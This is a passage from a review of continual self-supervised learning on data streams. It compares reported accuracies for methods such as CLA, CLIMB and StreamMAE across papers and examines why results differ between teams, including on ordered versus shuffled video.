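The same method can score very differently in two papers, even with the same budget. Lefebvre and colleagues reran several methods with SimSiam, using the public code from Cignoni and colleagues. Both teams report final accuracy after 20 tasks.

| Training with SimSiam | CIFAR-100, Cignoni and colleagues | CIFAR-100, Lefebvre and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Cignoni and colleagues | ImageNet-100, Lefebvre and colleagues |
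|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinRed | 41.8% | 37.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% |
| CLA-R | 42.9% | 33.2% | 43.2% | 39.0% |
| CLA-E | 43.1% | 33.3% | 44.4% | 41.3% |
| Shuffled data | 39.9% | 43.1% | 40.9% | 49.8% |

CLA beat shuffled training on both datasets in the first set of results, but in the second it trailed by about ten points on CIFAR-100 and at least eight on ImageNet-100. Only one team's runs therefore support the finding that a stream can train a network better than shuffled data.

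The buffer held 2,000 images in the first set and 2,500 in the second, so any effect of the change should have helped the replay methods. The newer CLA results on CIFAR-100 also varied much more between runs, with standard deviations above three points instead of 0.3. Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that SimSiam becomes unstable with CLA's distillation, but this does not explain why the original runs were stable or why shuffled training did better the second time.

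Differences this large matter when methods have similar scores. With SimCLR on ImageNet-100, CLA-E scored 45.1% in its own paper and 51.0% in the CLIMB paper. That 5.9-point difference is three times as large as CLIMB's lead over CLA-E.

Unequal tuning can also favour a new method. Cignoni and colleagues tuned the learning rate for every method, and the alignment weight for CLA. Lefebvre and colleagues tried 80 combinations of three settings for CLIMB and then tuned its memory settings, but left the other methods at their published settings. However, CLA-E's final accuracy on ImageNet-100 stayed at 51.0% when they gave it CLIMB's learning rate and alignment weight, so those two settings don't explain CLIMB's lead on that dataset.

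The number of steps per batch can also reverse a ranking. When Cignoni and colleagues used SimCLR on CIFAR-100, MinRed and reservoir replay beat CLA with one step per batch, but CLA-E did best with six. They found that slowly changing buffers help at first but lead to overfitting as the number of steps grows.

The choice of self-supervised loss also affects these comparisons. Masip and colleagues note that distillation losses that scale every feature vector to length 1 conflict with Barlow Twins, which standardises each feature across the batch. A method may therefore look weak only because it was combined with an unsuitable loss. They also report that SwAV, which groups images around learned prototypes, behaves differently under kNN and linear probes, so the choice of probe can favour one loss over another.

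These comparisons usually come from papers that introduce a new method, and SCALE, EVOLVE, CLA and CLIMB each performed best overall in their own papers. SCALE then came last in both later comparisons at the high budget. Results from another team are more informative, but they also depend on how carefully that team sets up a competitor's method.

### Newer tests on continuous video

The CLA and CLIMB benchmarks use photographs, so they do not test how methods handle near-identical neighbouring frames. Martinović and colleagues compared several methods on video of a 12-hour walk through London, using a small vision transformer (ViT-S) that started from random weights. They then fine-tuned the whole network with labels and tested it on tasks including ImageNet classification and Cityscapes, where the network labels every pixel of a street scene. The Cityscapes score measures the overlap between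 predicted and correct regions.

| Training on the video | ImageNet accuracy | Cityscapes score |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 71.9% | 47.7 |
| MoCo v3, contrastive | 68.7% | 52.0 |
| Memory Storyboard, with replay | 71.0% | 49.2 |
| DINO, matches an EMA copy of itself | 72.7% | 53.2 |
| MAE, reconstructs hidden patches | 77.1% | 61.3 |
| StreamMAE | 77.5% | 63.8 |
| MAE on shuffled frames | 77.0% | 63.5 |

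StreamMAE, the paper's own method, keeps MAE's loss but makes the batches more varied. It changes the frames' colours, trains on a random quarter of the frames in each window, and favours crops with movement. It also randomly skips network layers during training to reduce overfitting.

Memory Storyboard did much worse in the London test than in Yang and Ren's original tests, where it outperformed earlier continual-learning methods. The London test used different footage and fine-tuning instead of a linear probe, so it does not directly contradict their result. But it suggests that, on video, a loss that can handle near-identical frames matters more than a replay buffer.

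Fine-tuning hides much of the damage caused by training on ordered video, evidently because the ImageNet labels repair most of it. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, ordinary MAE scored about the same whether it had been trained on ordered or shuffled frames. When Martinović and colleagues instead froze the encoder and trained only a small attention layer and a linear classifier, MAE scored 33.4% with ordered training and 40.0% with shuffled training, while StreamMAE scored 40.2%.

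A larger network made the problem worse. ViT-B has about four times as many weights as the small network, but with it ordinary MAE trained on ordered video scored 58.2 on Cityscapes, three points lower. Trained on shuffled frames, the larger network scored 67.8, and StreamMAE reached 69.0 on the ordered video. A larger network therefore helps only if the training method works on similar frames. Taylor and colleagues also found that SCALE was less accurate with larger encoders, but their tests used photographs, and the cause may be different.

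To find out why order mattered, Martinović and colleagues shuffled the frames once and then fed them through the same sliding window. Successive batches still shared almost all their frames, but the frames within each batch were varied. The larger network scored 68.8, slightly higher than with ordinary shuffled training. Order therefore mattered because it put near-duplicates in the same batch, while the overlap between successive batches did no measurable harm to MAE.

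StreamMAE has no long-term buffer, but it still uses substantial memory and compute. Its window holds 2,048 frames, which is about nine minutes of video and nearly as many images as CLIMB stores. The window moves one frame at a time, so the network trains on each frame about 512 times. The budget formula gives roughly 83 million backward passes for the 12-hour video, about nine times the budget of the ImageNet-100 experiments. The method may not work as well on a device that can run only a few steps per batch.

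StreamMAE kept improving with more video. The larger network's Cityscapes score rose from 69.0 after 12 hours of video to 73.8 after 50 hours and 74.0 after 95. Four passes through the original 12 hours gave 71.7, so new scenes helped more than repetition. On KrishnaCAM, where earlier methods had failed without a varied buffer, StreamMAE scored 72.2, compared with 67.9 for ordinary MAE on the ordered stream and 71.7 on shuffled frames.

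Averaging weights also helped on this unlabelled stream. Martinović and colleagues averaged four copies of the larger network, saved at points from 40% of the way through the 95-hour video to the end. The Cityscapes score rose from 74.0 to 75.5, while ImageNet accuracy barely changed. They suggest that copies from different stages retain complementary information. But averaging can also smooth out noise from recent updates, especially because the learning rate never decreased during training, so the gain alone does not show that averaging recovered forgotten features.
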